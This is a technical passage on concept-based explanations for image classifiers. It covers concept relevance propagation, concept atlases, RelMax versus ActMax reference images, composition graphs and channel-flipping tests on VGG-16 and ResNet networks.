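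The label "dots" is a human interpretation, and the computation does not depend on it. *Toward Simple and Robust Contrastive Explanations for Image Classification* (2025) therefore treats naming concepts as optional. But a reader who wants to know why the network classified the bird as a "Northern Flicker" needs names, and for this network they were hard to find. The training data contain only birds, so the reference images for a channel often show several birds of one species, and the concept could be their beak shape, their posture or any of the many markings they share.

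Achtibat and colleagues got around this by adding photographs from ImageNet, a large collection that covers a thousand mostly everyday categories. Among these more varied pictures, one channel's reference images shared only small dots, about three pixels across, and another's shared only a red spot. (The text numbers these channels 130 and 10, but a caption swaps the numbers, so anyone repeating the analysis should check.) However, the bird network never learned to classify most of the added pictures, so they show what a channel responds to outside its normal use.

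Whole photographs can also mislead. Achtibat and colleagues admit that in one set of reference images they focused on a striking red dot on a bird's head, while the channel responded to the stripes on its breast. To show only the parts that drove the channel, they crop each reference image to the area that can affect the most active neuron, compute a heatmap for the channel within the crop, and black out everything below a threshold, such as 40% of the maximum.

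### The concept atlas

Several conditional heatmaps side by side are tiring to compare. The concept atlas merges them into one picture. A segmentation algorithm first divides the photograph into superpixels, small regions of similar colour that tend to follow the outlines of objects. For each region $\mathcal{I}_k$, the program adds up every channel's relevance and finds the largest total:

$$c_k^\star = \arg\max_c \sum_{i \in \mathcal{I}_k} R_i(\mathbf{x}\,|\,\{L:\{y\},\ l:\{c\}\})$$

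Each channel has its own colour. The program fills the region with the colour of the winning channel $c_k^\star$ and overlays dots in the runner-up's colour.

In an atlas for a photograph of a green anole, a small lizard, the regions correspond to channels that Achtibat and colleagues interpret as lizard legs and heads, a dark spot with a bright border (on the eye), stone wall, green vegetation and a grainy texture. The grainy texture appears on both the wall and the animal's scales. A more worrying atlas is for a photograph of a man standing in water, which VGG-16 classified as "swimming trunks". The five most relevant channels concern his upper body, skin and hair and the water, and none is obviously connected with trunks. The network seems to have based its classification on the usual surroundings of trunks.

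That conclusion needs some caution, because five channels are a small part of a layer with 512. In a photograph of a tabby cat, the top channel ranked first or second in most regions of the image, yet it held only 5.8% of the total relevance. An atlas shows which channel leads in a region, but not by how much. If three channels have 2.1, 2.0 and 1.9 points in a region, the atlas fills the region with the first, shows the second as dots and leaves out the third.

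The winning channel is also the one with the most *positive* relevance, so evidence against the class never appears unless the user sorts channels by the absolute value of their relevance. Achtibat and colleagues sorted them this way for a network that labels faces as male or female. The network correctly labelled one face "female", but the heatmap had a patch of negative relevance around a bright yellow collar. The heatmap alone doesn't show whether the colour or the collar is responsible, and a viewer might assume the colour. Two of the five most influential channels had shirt collars in their reference images, which indicates that the network had learned to associate collars with men. The channels separate colour from shape in this example, as they do for the flicker's stripe.

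The atlas also depends on how finely the image is divided. Achtibat and colleagues made versions in which every pixel is its own region. These show smaller features but become noisy when many channels are involved or the heatmaps are grainy. To avoid marking the background with meaningless top channels, they colour only places where the relevance per pixel is at least a tenth of its maximum. For the single-pixel version, they estimate this density by smoothing the relevance over a 29 by 29 pixel window. They prefer density to raw pixel values because raw values penalise features that cover a large area, although a very faint, widespread texture could still fall below the threshold.

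### Starting from a region

The same sums can be used in reverse. The user marks a part of the photograph, and the program ranks all channels of a layer by their relevance there. This helps when the heatmap shows relevance in an unexpected place that the top channels do not account for. In one photograph of a hedge maze, four of the top five channels respond to stripes or parallel lines, which match the paths, and the fifth responds to green grass. The plain heatmap also marks trees and two corners of the picture, but these five channels explain little of the relevance there.

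In the tabby cat photograph, the heatmap for "tabby cat" puts a small amount of relevance on the flowers along the bottom, but none of the channels from the overall ranking looked like a flower channel. Achtibat and colleagues marked the flowers and ranked the channels by their relevance in that region. The top channel, with 6.1% of the region's relevance, has flowerpots in its reference images, and the second, with 5.4%, has reference images with pasture in the foreground. Vegetation therefore contributed to the network's support for "cat", but too little to show up in the overall ranking.

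Different parts of one animal can have quite different leading channels. In one layer, the top three channels for a white stork's beak concern colour ("red spot", "red-orange" and "red"), while the top three for its wing concern texture ("parallel lines", "finely lined" and "wooly"). The flicker's head and plumage presumably differ in a similar way, but a plain heatmap would colour both red.

Ranking channels for one region takes more computation than ranking them overall, because it requires propagating each channel's relevance to the pixels separately. The user can skip channels with almost no total relevance, since they are unlikely to matter in any region unless positive and negative amounts cancel.

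### What a channel is made of

A name such as "dots" is easy to understand, but channels in higher layers often get compound names that are less clear. For a photograph that VGG-16 classified as a bee-eater, a colourful insect-eating bird, Achtibat and colleagues singled out a channel that they call "animal on branch". Such a channel might respond to the bird, the branch or both, and its heatmap and reference images can't fully show which. They therefore broke it down into the lower-layer channels that fed it in this photograph and drew the result as a composition graph. Each node is a channel with its own reference images and heatmap, and the width of each line shows how much relevance flows along it.

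One backward pass conditioned on "animal on branch" gives the relevance that each channel in the layer below receives. One layer further down, the paths merge, so the same pass gives each channel's total but not how much of it came through each channel above. Suppose "animal on branch" passes 6 points to channel A and 4 to channel B, and channels P and Q in the layer below them receive 5 points each. A might have passed 5 to P and 1 to Q, while B passed all 4 to Q. The totals would be the same if A had passed 1 to P and 5 to Q, while B passed all 4 to P.

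A further pass with A as an additional condition decides between them, because it blocks everything B would have passed on. Each channel the user wants to split therefore needs its own backward pass. If the graph keeps the three strongest channels at every step, the first split takes one pass, the second three, and the third nine if every path stays separate. Keeping only the strongest channels at each step is a greedy search, which Xiong and colleagues criticise, and it can omit the strongest complete path.

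Researchers can use composition graphs to correct a channel's name. For a photograph of a leopard, Achtibat and colleagues split a channel called "animal in dry grassland" into lower-layer channels. The most relevant of these concern vegetation, with interpretations such as "trees, leaves and grass" and "bushy, strawy". A smaller part of the relevance went to channels for dotted and spotted patterns, which fit the leopard's coat. In this photograph, the channel therefore depended more on the grassland than on the animal, although "animal" comes first in its name. For the green anole, the channel for lizard legs and heads splits into channels for heads, eyes, scales, legs and tube-like objects, and the heatmaps for separate paths fall on either the head or the legs.

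The two lizard accounts explain the same score. One lists legs and heads, from the last convolutional layer, and the other lists eyes, scales and tubes, from slightly further down. Analysing the flicker in another layer would likewise have produced a different list, in which "dots" might have come second or not appeared at all. Achtibat and colleagues advise starting in the higher layers, where channels tend to be more specific to a class, and then working downwards. The choice of layer matters even more in a ResNet, because relevance can bypass a layer through the skip connections. They found one layer that carried on average more than half of the relevance and another that carried less than 1%. A list of the top channels in the low-relevance layer would explain almost nothing about the prediction, even if their reference images looked clear.

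### Running times

Most of the computation happens before anyone asks for an explanation. Achtibat and colleagues timed a VGG-16 with batch normalisation on two graphics cards from 2017 and 2018, using all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and all 13 convolutional layers.

| Step | When | GeForce GTX 1080 Ti | Titan RTX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect reference images | once per model | 27 min | 21 min |
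| Crop and mask them | once per model | 50 min | 28 min |
| Rank channels and compute heatmaps for the top ones | per explanation | under 1 s | under 1 s |
| Compute heatmaps for all 512 channels of one layer | per regional analysis | 11.6 s | 8 s |

Collecting takes one forward and one backward pass per image, so the time it takes grows in proportion to the size of the dataset. At the same speed, the full ImageNet training set of about 1.3 million images would take roughly nine to twelve hours. The time masking takes depends on the number of channels and the number of reference images per channel. A user who changes the network has to repeat both steps, since retraining can change what a channel encodes.

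The last row amounts to about 0.02 seconds per heatmap, because the program processes 16 or 32 of them at a time. The developers describe their Python code as not fully optimised, and newer hardware would be faster. Computing time is therefore a small obstacle for networks of this size, and a person needs far longer than a second to look at the pictures in each explanation.

### Explanations that nobody could read

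Achtibat and colleagues also show three predictions whose explanations they could not interpret. In the first, a photograph of a lamp shade, several of the five most relevant channels seem to encode either the shade's brushy texture and warm colour or the texture of its lower edge, but their heatmaps cover both places and don't show which. In a photograph of a koala, the heatmaps of four of the five channels highlight the animal's face. Three of these channels might encode the fur, the eye or both, and the remaining channel appears to represent a tapered shape with no obvious counterpart in a koala.

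The third case, from the bird network, is a gray catbird. Two channels clearly respond to gray, and two others might respond to particular kinds of heads. The last channel's reference images show gray birds with long, straight beaks, so it could encode the colour or the straight line. The flicker's channels were similarly ambiguous until Achtibat and colleagues added pictures from ImageNet, and they suggest doing the same here.

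They give four possible causes of explanations that are hard to read:

- Several channels encode the same or very similar concepts.
- A channel's concept is too abstract or vague for people, or the channel is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things.
- The reference images are poor, for example because they lack variety.
- The conditional heatmap does not single out one feature in the photograph.

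More pictures help with the third cause, and a composition graph, which the researchers suggest for the lamp shade, may help with the fourth. Grouping similar channels would shorten the list where the first cause applies. The second is harder to fix, since a network's concepts need not match people's. In the researchers' experience, concepts are more distinct in more accurate networks, and more distinct in networks like VGG-16 than in ResNets. The flicker was explained on a ResNet, so it is a fairly demanding example.

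Neither three failures nor hand-picked successes can show how often such cases occur. The number of concepts in an explanation also makes it harder to interpret. For photographs of teapots and vases, *Toward Simple and Robust Contrastive Explanations for Image Classification* reports a median explanation length of about 17 with concepts of very strong relevance and 78 with concepts of low relevance. Even the shorter explanations give a reader more to take in than the flicker's dots, red spot, black eyes and stripes.

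## Choosing example images: a channel for cars and reptile skin

A conditional heatmap doesn't show what a channel encodes. If the heatmap marks a bird's beak, the channel may respond to the colour orange, to a pointed shape, to a smooth surface or to beaks. All four are at the same spot, so no heatmap of that photograph can separate them. Other photographs can, because some contain pointed shapes that aren't orange. Achtibat and colleagues arrived at the names "dots" and "red spot" for the flicker through comparisons of this kind, so the names are only as reliable as the images they compared.

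### Four ways to rank a dataset

Nobody can look through 50,000 images for every channel of a network. Researchers instead give each image a score for the channel, sort the dataset by that score and keep the top $k$ images, often eight. ActMax uses the channel's activation as the score. A channel has one value at every position, and there are two common ways to turn these into a single number:

$$\mathcal{T}^{\text{act}}_{\text{sum}}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_i z_i(\mathbf{x}), \qquad \mathcal{T}^{\text{act}}_{\text{max}}(\mathbf{x}) = \max_i z_i(\mathbf{x})$$

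Here $i$ runs over the positions in the channel, and $z_i$ is the value before the ReLU. Negative values lower the sum, so some users apply the ReLU first.

RelMax replaces the activation with relevance:

$$\mathcal{T}^{\text{rel}}_{\text{sum}}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_i R_i(\mathbf{x}|\theta), \qquad \mathcal{T}^{\text{rel}}_{\text{max}}(\mathbf{x}) = \max_i R_i(\mathbf{x}|\theta)$$

The condition set $\theta$ must include an output class, because relevance is always relative to some class score. This can be the image's labelled class, the predicted class or any other class the user chooses. RelMax ranks an image high if the channel contributed a large amount to that class's score, whereas ActMax ranks images by how strongly they activate the channel.

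The sum favours images in which a feature covers a large area or occurs many times, such as the texture of water, while the maximum favours a single strong instance. The better choice for a channel depends on the size of the feature it encodes, which the user doesn't know in advance. Achtibat and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Zhi Chen, Yijie Bei and Cynthia Rudin, who found that the sum worked better for ActMax in lower layers and the maximum in higher ones. Chen and her co-authors proposed a compromise that takes the maximum within small neighbourhoods and then adds up those maxima.

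### Channel 350

The two methods differ most clearly on channel 350 of features.26, the second-last convolutional layer of VGG-16. Under ActMax, it looks like a channel for vehicles. Of the ten ImageNet classes that activate it most strongly on average, eight are vehicles, including ambulances, fire trucks and pickups, and the other two are bananas and artichokes. The top images show cars in intense colours and vegetables with a coarse pattern.

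Under RelMax, the three leading classes are alligator, limousine and crocodile, and the images share gray rather than bright colours. The network seems to use the coarse-pattern detector mainly for reptile skin. Achtibat and colleagues write that, in hindsight, the bananas and artichokes match the structure of reptile scales but have much more saturated colours than the animals.

They also checked how much the channel contributed to the classification of the top image in each ranking. For the top RelMax image, an alligator, channel 350 was the second most relevant channel in its layer, with 5.1% of the total absolute relevance (the sum of all relevances, ignoring sign). For the top ActMax image, an ambulance, it ranked 27th with 0.8%, so the channel contributed little to the classification of the image that activated it most.

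RelMax picked the alligator because the channel's relevance was high there, so the 5.1% is hardly independent evidence for RelMax. The ambulance figure is more informative, since nothing in ActMax forces it to be low. It still isn't negligible, because an equal split among 512 channels would give each about 0.2%, and channel 350 had four times that.

It is also unclear from the reference images how many concepts the channel encodes. Achtibat and colleagues call it polysemantic, because cars and coarse patterns have little to do with each other. But they also suggest that its concept centres on texture and the colour gray, which would make it one concept that limousines and alligators share.

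### How a strong activation can count for nothing

A channel can be very active and still have no relevance, because the layers above may discard what it sends them. Take a single neuron $y = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ whose output is the class score, and four images that activate $x_1$ and $x_2$ to different degrees:

| Image | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $y$ | Relevances of $x_1$ and $x_2$, basic rule | Relevances of $x_1$ and $x_2$, z-plus |
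|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5 | 6 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Q | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2, −1 | 1, 0 |
| R | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4, −3 | 1, 0 |
| S | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |

Image P has the highest activation for both features, so ActMax would choose it to represent either of them. But 5 − 6 is negative, so the ReLU returns zero and there is no relevance to pass down. In image Q, $x_1$ is less than half as active, yet the neuron fires. The basic LRP rule gives $x_1$ 2/1 of the score and $x_2$ −1/1, so their relevances are 2 and −1. Achtibat and colleagues make the same argument with two clusters of points and unspecified weights.

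Images R and S show how RelMax ranks the images where the neuron fires. Under the basic rule, relevance equals activation times gradient, and the gradient for $x_1$ is 1 whenever $y$ is positive. RelMax therefore ranks images as ActMax does, but leaves out those where $y$ is not positive, and R comes first. Under z-plus, $x_1$ receives exactly the whole score, so S comes first because nothing in that image counted against $x_1$. The choice of reference images thus depends on the LRP rules, as the heatmaps do.

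RelMax does not find useful examples for the feature $x_2$, which can only lower this score. Its relevance is never above zero, so the top-ranked images are those in which it had no effect on the score. To find out what such a channel encodes, the user has to sort by the most negative relevance or choose a class that the channel supports.

It is hard to tell from the available measurements how often real activations go unused like this. Achtibat and colleagues plotted activation against relevance in an intermediate layer of a ResNet. For one strongly activating neuron, the correlation across images was 0.547, so activation accounted for about 30% of the variation in relevance. They also compared the average activation and average relevance of all the neurons in one channel, and found a correlation of only 0.111. The neurons in a channel differ only in position, so this second figure means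 that the places where the channel is usually most active are mostly not the places where it usually counts most. That is little help in choosing images. The 0.547 is more useful for that, but it comes from a single neuron.

### Two green channels

In the first layer of a network, we can compare the reference images with the weights. Channels 38 and 55 in the first layer of the bird network both have green images at the top of their ActMax rankings, but the RelMax images for channel 55 are yellow. In a photograph with green and yellow parts, both channels are most active on the green. The conditional heatmap for channel 38 also peaks on a green patch, but the one for channel 55 peaks on the bird's yellow feathers.

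The filters of channels 38 and 55 both act directly on the pixel colours and have large weights for green. Red strongly suppresses channel 38, while blue suppresses channel 55. Yellow on a screen is red and green without blue, so it turns channel 38 off but leaves channel 55 active. Achtibat and colleagues confirmed this with single-colour patches of 7 by 7 pixels, the size of the filters. Adding red to a green patch sharply reduced the activation of channel 38 but barely reduced that of channel 55.

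The weights therefore support both rankings. Pure green activates channel 55 at least as strongly as yellow does, so "green" correctly describes its strongest stimulus, while "yellow" describes what the network uses the channel for when it classifies birds. Achtibat and colleagues call this the channel's true purpose, which goes a little further than the evidence, because the same filter might be relevant mostly for green in a network that classifies frogs. They recommend looking at both sets of images, and this example supports that advice.

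### Sum against maximum

Another weakness of ActMax is that its images can change completely depending on whether it uses the sum or the maximum. For channel 126, in the same layer as channel 350, the top images show bow ties and neckties under the maximum but round shapes and orange things under the sum. For channel 323, one layer higher, they show maritime scenes under the sum and mostly long-haired dog legs under the maximum. With RelMax, the top images show ties for channel 126 and maritime scenes for channel 323 under both the sum and the maximum.

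The size of the features explains these failures. A tie takes up a small part of a photograph, so a strong response to it adds up to less than a weak response spread over the whole image. Water fills large areas, but a strong response to fur in one spot can exceed the maximum response to water. Some further support for the ties comes from a network that labels faces as male or female, which Achtibat and colleagues fine-tuned from a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet. In that network, channel 126 of the same layer is one of the two shirt-collar channels.

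Achtibat and colleagues also compared the lists for the channels in all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16, using the top 8 and the top 32 images. For each channel, they measured how many images the sum list and the maximum list had in common. These two lists generally overlapped more for RelMax than for ActMax, and they conclude that RelMax is more robust. When they compared RelMax lists with ActMax lists, the overlap was highest under the sum but still below 0.3.

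Low overlap is hard to interpret in the lower layers. Thousands of images contain red stripes, so two lists of eight can show the same concept without sharing an image. In higher layers, a channel may encode trumpets, which few images contain, so low overlap is stronger evidence that the lists show different concepts.

High overlap between the sum list and the maximum list doesn't prove that the images show the channel's concept, however. If images were ranked by class score alone, the two lists would be identical for every channel but would contain no information about any of them. RelMax has a mild form of this defect. Relevance is a share of the class score, so a confident prediction leaves more relevance to distribute among the channels. Both RelMax lists therefore tend to include the same confidently classified images, which raises their overlap whether or not those images show the channel's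 concept well.

Achtibat and colleagues note the preference for confident predictions themselves and regard it as an advantage in most situations, since it keeps out images that the network can't classify. They also concede that it is difficult to measure which images explain a concept better. Channel 323 does respond to dog legs, so when they call the dog legs potentially misleading examples for it, they are already using relevance as the standard.

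### Crops and masks

Even a well-chosen photograph contains far more than the concept, so Achtibat and colleagues cropped and masked the reference images for the flicker. They find the area to keep by applying LRP's flat rule from a single neuron down to the pixels. This gives some relevance to every pixel that can affect the neuron, and these pixels make up its receptive field. Neurons near the edge of a channel have smaller receptive fields within the image, because part of their window lies outside it. The receptive field of a neuron in a fully connected layer is the whole image, so cropping removes nothing.

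The next step is to compute a heatmap within the crop. If the backward pass starts at the channel, with its activations as the initial relevance, the heatmap shows what stimulated the channel, regardless of class. If it starts at a class score and passes through the channel, the heatmap shows which parts of the crop supported that class through the channel. For channel 55 and a picture with both colours, the first heatmap would presumably favour green and the second yellow. Both heatmaps locate the feature more precisely than Network Dissection, which enlarges the activation grid and so blurs it.

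Achtibat and colleagues smooth the heatmap before they black out the parts below the threshold. The parts that remain visible can be surprising. One set of reference images for an orange-red channel includes a field of flowers, but the channel responded only to red and orange pots near the bottom left corner. In a photograph of a drilling machine, a blue spark stands out, but the channel being examined responded to hair-like sparks on the right.

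Masks can also hide context that a viewer needs. If a channel responds to red only on the head of a bird, a strict mask may leave just red patches, and a viewer will name the colour and miss the head. Keeping the unmasked crops as well is therefore useful.

### One set of images per class

A single list of eight images can also be too varied. The top RelMax images for one channel may come from eight different classes, and the viewer then has to work out what a strawberry, a vehicle and a bird have in common. Or all eight may show only one of the channel's uses.

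RelMax can produce a separate list of images for each class. The program computes the channel's average relevance for every class, keeps the classes with the highest averages, and ranks the images by the channel's relevance for each of these classes. For channel 457 in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, the top three classes are strawberry, ambulance and hen. The relevant parts are berries, stripes and the fleshy growths on the hens' heads, all red. For channel 209 in the same layer, the classes are thimble, limpkin (a speckled wading bird) and chain mail, which share a texture of small, regular dots.

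In these two cases, the lists together point to one property, but in others they show that a channel has several uses. A small network that classifies pictures of clothing has a channel for thin lines that supports "trouser" when it responds to narrow legs and "bag" when it responds to handles. For channel 350, lists for "limousine" and "alligator" would show both uses side by side, but dividing the channel's relevance between them within a single photograph requires methods for splitting polysemantic channels.

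Users of ActMax can also sort by class, but they need labels to do it, and they have to assume that a strong activation in a photograph of a strawberry has something to do with strawberries. The channel may be responding to the bowl, or it may lower the network's score for "strawberry". RelMax needs no labels because the program can compute relevance for "strawberry" in any image.

### Pictures from another dataset

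The bird network's reference images had the opposite problem, so Achtibat and colleagues added ImageNet pictures. But RelMax tends to rank images higher when the network's prediction is confident. A bird network usually gives low scores to pictures of teapots and fire engines, which leaves little relevance to distribute, so these pictures end up near the bottom of the ranking.

The remedy is to divide each relevance by the total absolute relevance in the layer:

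$$R_{\text{norm}}(\mathbf{x}|\theta) = \frac{R(\mathbf{x}|\theta)}{\sum_k |R_k(\mathbf{x}|\theta)|}$$

Suppose a channel has a relevance of 2 in a photograph of a bird, where the absolute relevances in the layer add up to 20, and a relevance of 0.8 in a borrowed picture, where they add up to 2. The bird photograph has the higher raw relevance, but normalisation divides each relevance by its layer's sum, which gives 0.1 for the bird and 0.4 for the borrowed picture, so the borrowed picture ranks higher. For three channels of the bird network, including one for blue, normalisation brought many more ImageNet pictures into the examples, and Achtibat and colleagues found that these focused more on the concept itself.

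Normalisation also removes the protection against meaningless predictions, because a picture can rank first even if its score for every bird species is close to zero. A channel's share of such a small score is weak evidence of how the network uses that channel. The unnormalised list from the original data shows the channel in its normal use, so the borrowed pictures are better used as a supplement to that list. Sometimes they are the only option, for instance when privacy rules prevent a hospital from showing its patients' images.

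### How far to trust example images

The most serious criticism of feature visualisation is that synthetic images can misrepresent what a unit responds to in photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) deliberately built networks that produce false visualisations. They started with a unit that responds to feathers in the last layer of Inception-V1, an image classifier, and wired it into a small circuit with a unit for doughnuts and a detector that distinguishes photographs from synthetic images. The circuit passes on the feather unit's response to photographs and the doughnut unit's response to synthetic images. Synthesis starts from random noise, and the image never looks like a photograph along the way, so anyone who visualises the manipulated unit gets a doughnut, although the unit doesn't respond to doughnuts in photographs. When Geirhos and colleagues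 manipulated every unit in the last layer like this, the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

Ordinary networks have a similar problem. Geirhos and colleagues fed synthetic images for the classes of an unmodified Inception-V1 back into the network and compared the activations with those from photographs. In the first two thirds of the layers, the activations for a synthetic image and a photograph of the same class were about as dissimilar as those for photographs of unrelated classes. A synthetic image that the network processes so differently can't explain how the network processes photographs.

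Neither result applies directly to RelMax or to ActMax with dataset images, because these methods show real photographs. Achtibat and colleagues had already decided against synthetic images for another reason, citing user studies in which people found them more abstract and harder to interpret than real ones. Geirhos and colleagues recommend adding dataset images to any visualisation, but warn that an adversary can manipulate those too. Using relevance does not prevent this, because two networks with identical answers can distribute relevance differently among their channels, as networks A and B did in the three-pixel example.

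The theoretical argument by Geirhos and colleagues is harder to rebut. They take understanding a unit to mean being able to predict its activation for a new image. They prove that if nothing else is known about the network, knowing which inputs give the highest and lowest activation can't guarantee a better prediction than always guessing the midpoint between those two values, because knowing where a function peaks gives almost no information about its shape elsewhere.

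The theorem concerns the exact extremes over all possible inputs, so it doesn't strictly cover a list of top photographs, but the same worry applies. Eight images out of 50,000 are the top 0.016%, and a channel may do something quite different on the rest. RelMax selects by a more useful quantity than ActMax, but it also shows only the top-ranked images. Including photographs from the middle of the ranking would be an easy safeguard, because a viewer who has named a channel "reptile skin" could check whether the name still fits. Geirhos and colleagues advise using feature visualisation to explore a network, not to confirm a claim about it. That is sensible advice for reference images too, and channel names based on them are best treated as guesses to test by other means.

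### Leaving the naming to a machine

Naming channels by hand from pictures is slow, and two people may choose different names. Achtibat and colleagues got suggested labels for the explanations in their user study from MILAN, an image-to-text model that describes what a set of masked reference images has in common. They corrected the suggestions by hand where necessary.

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) replaces the person who interprets the example images with a multimodal foundation model, a large network that processes both pictures and text. SemanticLens represents each neuron of the network under study by a vector, a list of numbers that stands for the neuron's meaning. Users can then search the network for a concept, or compare vectors from different networks to see whether the networks have learned similar things. For networks with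 thousands of channels, this is far more practical than asking somebody to look at eight pictures for each channel.

The speed doesn't improve the underlying examples. If channel 350's examples came from ActMax, its vector would mostly describe brightly coloured vehicles, and a search for reptile skin would probably miss the channel. With examples from RelMax, a single vector would have to represent both limousines and alligators.

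## Switching off the most relevant channels of VGG-16

CRP's ranked lists of channels are only useful if the rankings reflect what the network relies on. Achtibat and colleagues tested this on a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet by switching off the channels at the top of a list and checking whether the prediction got worse. They modelled this procedure, channel flipping, on pixel flipping, in which Bach and colleagues altered the most relevant pixels of an image.

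They drew 250 photographs at random, using only those that the network classified with a probability above 50%. For each photograph they ranked the 512 channels of features.28, the last convolutional layer, by total relevance for the predicted class. They set the activations of the top channel to zero, recorded the new output for that class, zeroed the next channel as well, and continued down the list. Then they repeated the procedure in reverse order, starting with the channels that counted most against the class. The averages for features.28 were:

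| | 85% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channels that together hold this share of the positive relevance | 58 | 74 | 100 |
| Channels to remove, most relevant first, to cut the confidence by this much | 14 | 16 | 20 |
| Channels left when the confidence has fallen by this much, least relevant removed first | 4 | 3 | 2 |

With the 14 most relevant channels switched off, the other 498 together produce only 15% of the original confidence. In the reverse run, the four most relevant channels alone produce about 15%. About 300 of the 512 channels play no part in an average prediction.

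Achtibat and colleagues wanted to know how many concepts a person must look at to understand a prediction, and they answer "not that many" in a footnote. Most of their explanations, however, show fewer than twenty concepts. In the tabby cat photograph, the top channel held 5.8% of the relevance, so the top five held at most 29%.

### Why 20 channels can outweigh the other 492

The top 100 channels hold 95% of the relevance, but removing only 20 eliminates 95% of the confidence. One likely reason is that relevance divides up the class score, while a classifier's confidence is normally a probability, which a function called softmax computes by comparing the scores of all classes. Suppose the right class has a score of 12 and the only other class with a comparable score has 9. Softmax gives the right class a probability of 95%. If we remove channels that supplied a third of its score, leaving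 it with 8, and the other class stays at 9, the probability falls by nearly three quarters, to 27%.

(Achtibat and colleagues refer to the recorded output both as a logit, which is the raw score, and as a confidence, so it is not certain how much of the gap this explains.)

The other reason is that channels interact, so the effect of removing one depends on which others are still there. Take two channels with activations $h_1 = 5$ and $h_2 = 4$, and a network that computes the larger of the two:

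$$a_1 = \text{ReLU}(h_1 - h_2) = 1, \qquad a_2 = \text{ReLU}(h_2) = 4, \qquad f = a_1 + a_2 = 5$$

Without $h_1$ the score is 4, and without $h_2$ it is still 5. Without both it is 0. Four ways of measuring the channels' importance give four different answers:

| Measure | $h_1$ | $h_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance under the basic LRP rule | 5 | 0 |
| Relevance under z-plus | 1 | 4 |
| Shapley value | 3 | 2 |
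| Score lost when only this channel goes | 1 | 0 |

The first three rows each add up to the full score of 5 but divide it differently, and z-plus reverses the order of the two channels. The single removals add up to only 1, because each channel can stand in for the other. All of these numbers are valid. Relevance describes how the network arrived at the score with both channels present, while removal shows what the network does when one is missing. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists confusing attribution with causal effect as a common failure.

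Channel flipping can still help to choose between rules. When channels are switched off in the order given by the basic rule, the score drops from 5 to 4, then to 0. The z-plus ranking starts with the dispensable channel, so the score stays at 5 before dropping to 0, and this ranking does worse on the test.

### A ranking, not a set of shares

The flipping curve depends only on the order of the channels. Doubling the relevance of the top channel in every photograph would not change the curve. The experiment therefore supports the claim that highly ranked channels matter more than low-ranked ones, but not the claim that a particular channel supplied 5.1% of a prediction.

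The flipping experiment also provides limited evidence about individual ranks. Achtibat and colleagues cite it to argue that channel 350, which ranked 27th for the ambulance, made no significant contribution. But by the time the program reaches rank 27, the confidence has typically fallen by more than 95%, so removing another channel can't lower it much further. The reverse run is better evidence because it removes low-ranked channels while the important ones are still active. However, its early removals include channels with negative relevance, and removing these usually raises the confidence, which can hide later losses.

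The experiment compares the relevance ranking only with its own reverse, which is a weak test. A channel that is inactive in a photograph has no relevance, and zeroing it changes nothing, so any ranking that puts inactive channels last will do reasonably well in the reverse run. Many of the 300 uninvolved channels are probably inactive. A stricter test would also rank channels by activation alone, by gradient and, for a small sample, by estimated Shapley values, which need many runs of the network on different combinations of channels.

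Ranking the channels of features.28 by activation times gradient would probably work about as well as ranking them by relevance, because the two quantities are close just below the fully connected layers. The impressive results for features.28 therefore support the simpler quantity about as much as they support CRP. They provide no evidence about the z-plus rule, which applies only in lower layers.

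Nor does the experiment test the names that people give to channels.

### Lower layers and a ResNet

Achtibat and colleagues repeated the experiment in features.14, which has 256 channels, and in features.0, the first layer, which has 64. In both, the same share of the relevance is spread over a larger fraction of the channels than in features.28. Removing a few of the top channels still causes a large drop in confidence, but the decline is more gradual, and in the reverse run the confidence falls earlier. The ranking therefore separates important from unimportant channels less sharply in these layers.

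Their explanation is that the lower layers encode edges, colour gradients and other simple features that many classes share and that can partly replace one another. This is plausible, since a network that loses one detector for slanted edges may have several others.

They also zeroed the channels of two ResNet-34 layers. The layer they had used for the flicker had about 52% of the relevance, and zeroing its channels had a strong effect. The other layer had about 0.6%, and the mean confidence was still above 80% of its original value when every channel was off.

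The layer with more relevance also mattered more. It is less clear that relevance is proportional to a layer's effect, because a layer with 0.6% of the relevance could still account for a loss of almost a fifth of the confidence.

### Activations the network has never seen

Switching off the 20 most relevant channels in a layer and leaving the other 492 unchanged creates a pattern of activations that probably did not occur in training, although it is normal for a single channel in a ReLU network to be zero. Part of the drop in confidence may come from this unusual pattern instead of a loss of evidence. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* warns of the same problem for methods that black out parts of an image, such as occlusion and SHAP.

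The reverse run is a partial control. It ends with more than 500 silent channels, which is at least as strange a state for the network, yet the confidence lasts much longer, so strangeness alone can't explain the gap between the two curves. Strangeness could still exaggerate the drop in the forward run, because the most relevant channels tend to have large activations and removing them changes the layer more.

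Achtibat and colleagues also used zeroing to test whether VGG-16 recognised "swimming trunks" partly by the man's bare skin, as the concept atlas had suggested. They ranked the channels by their relevance on the skin and zeroed them one after another, and the confidence in "swimming trunks" fell quickly. This is stronger evidence than the atlas, which could show only that the skin channels had received relevance.

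In another experiment they replaced activations instead of deleting them. They had trained a VGG-16 to classify photographs of skin lesions, and with CRP they had found that a channel in features.28 responded to the colourful band-aids in many of the pictures. They took the activations for the band-aid region of one photograph and gradually blended them into 160 photographs without band-aids. On average, the score for melanocytic nevus, a benign mole, rose more than that of any other class. The relevance of the band-aid channels also rose, and in some cases the predicted class changed. They then blended the average activations from a picture of plain skin into 25 photographs with band-aids, and both the score for the mole and the relevance of the band-aid channels fell.

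These activations come from real photographs, so they are closer to the network's usual activations than a block of zeros, even if the combination is artificial. Unlike channel flipping, the experiment also tests a concept that a person has named. However, because the researchers copied all 512 channels within the region, the result shows that the network responds to band-aids, but not how much of the response came from the one channel CRP had identified.

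### Heatmaps that ignore the last layers

All these experiments check the relevance scores against the network's behaviour. A more fundamental criticism concerns the arithmetic that produces the scores. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed a sanity check for heatmaps. It involves replacing the trained weights with random ones layer by layer, starting at the last layer and working back towards the first, and recomputing the heatmap after each layer. The network's output changes, so a heatmap that explains the output should change too.

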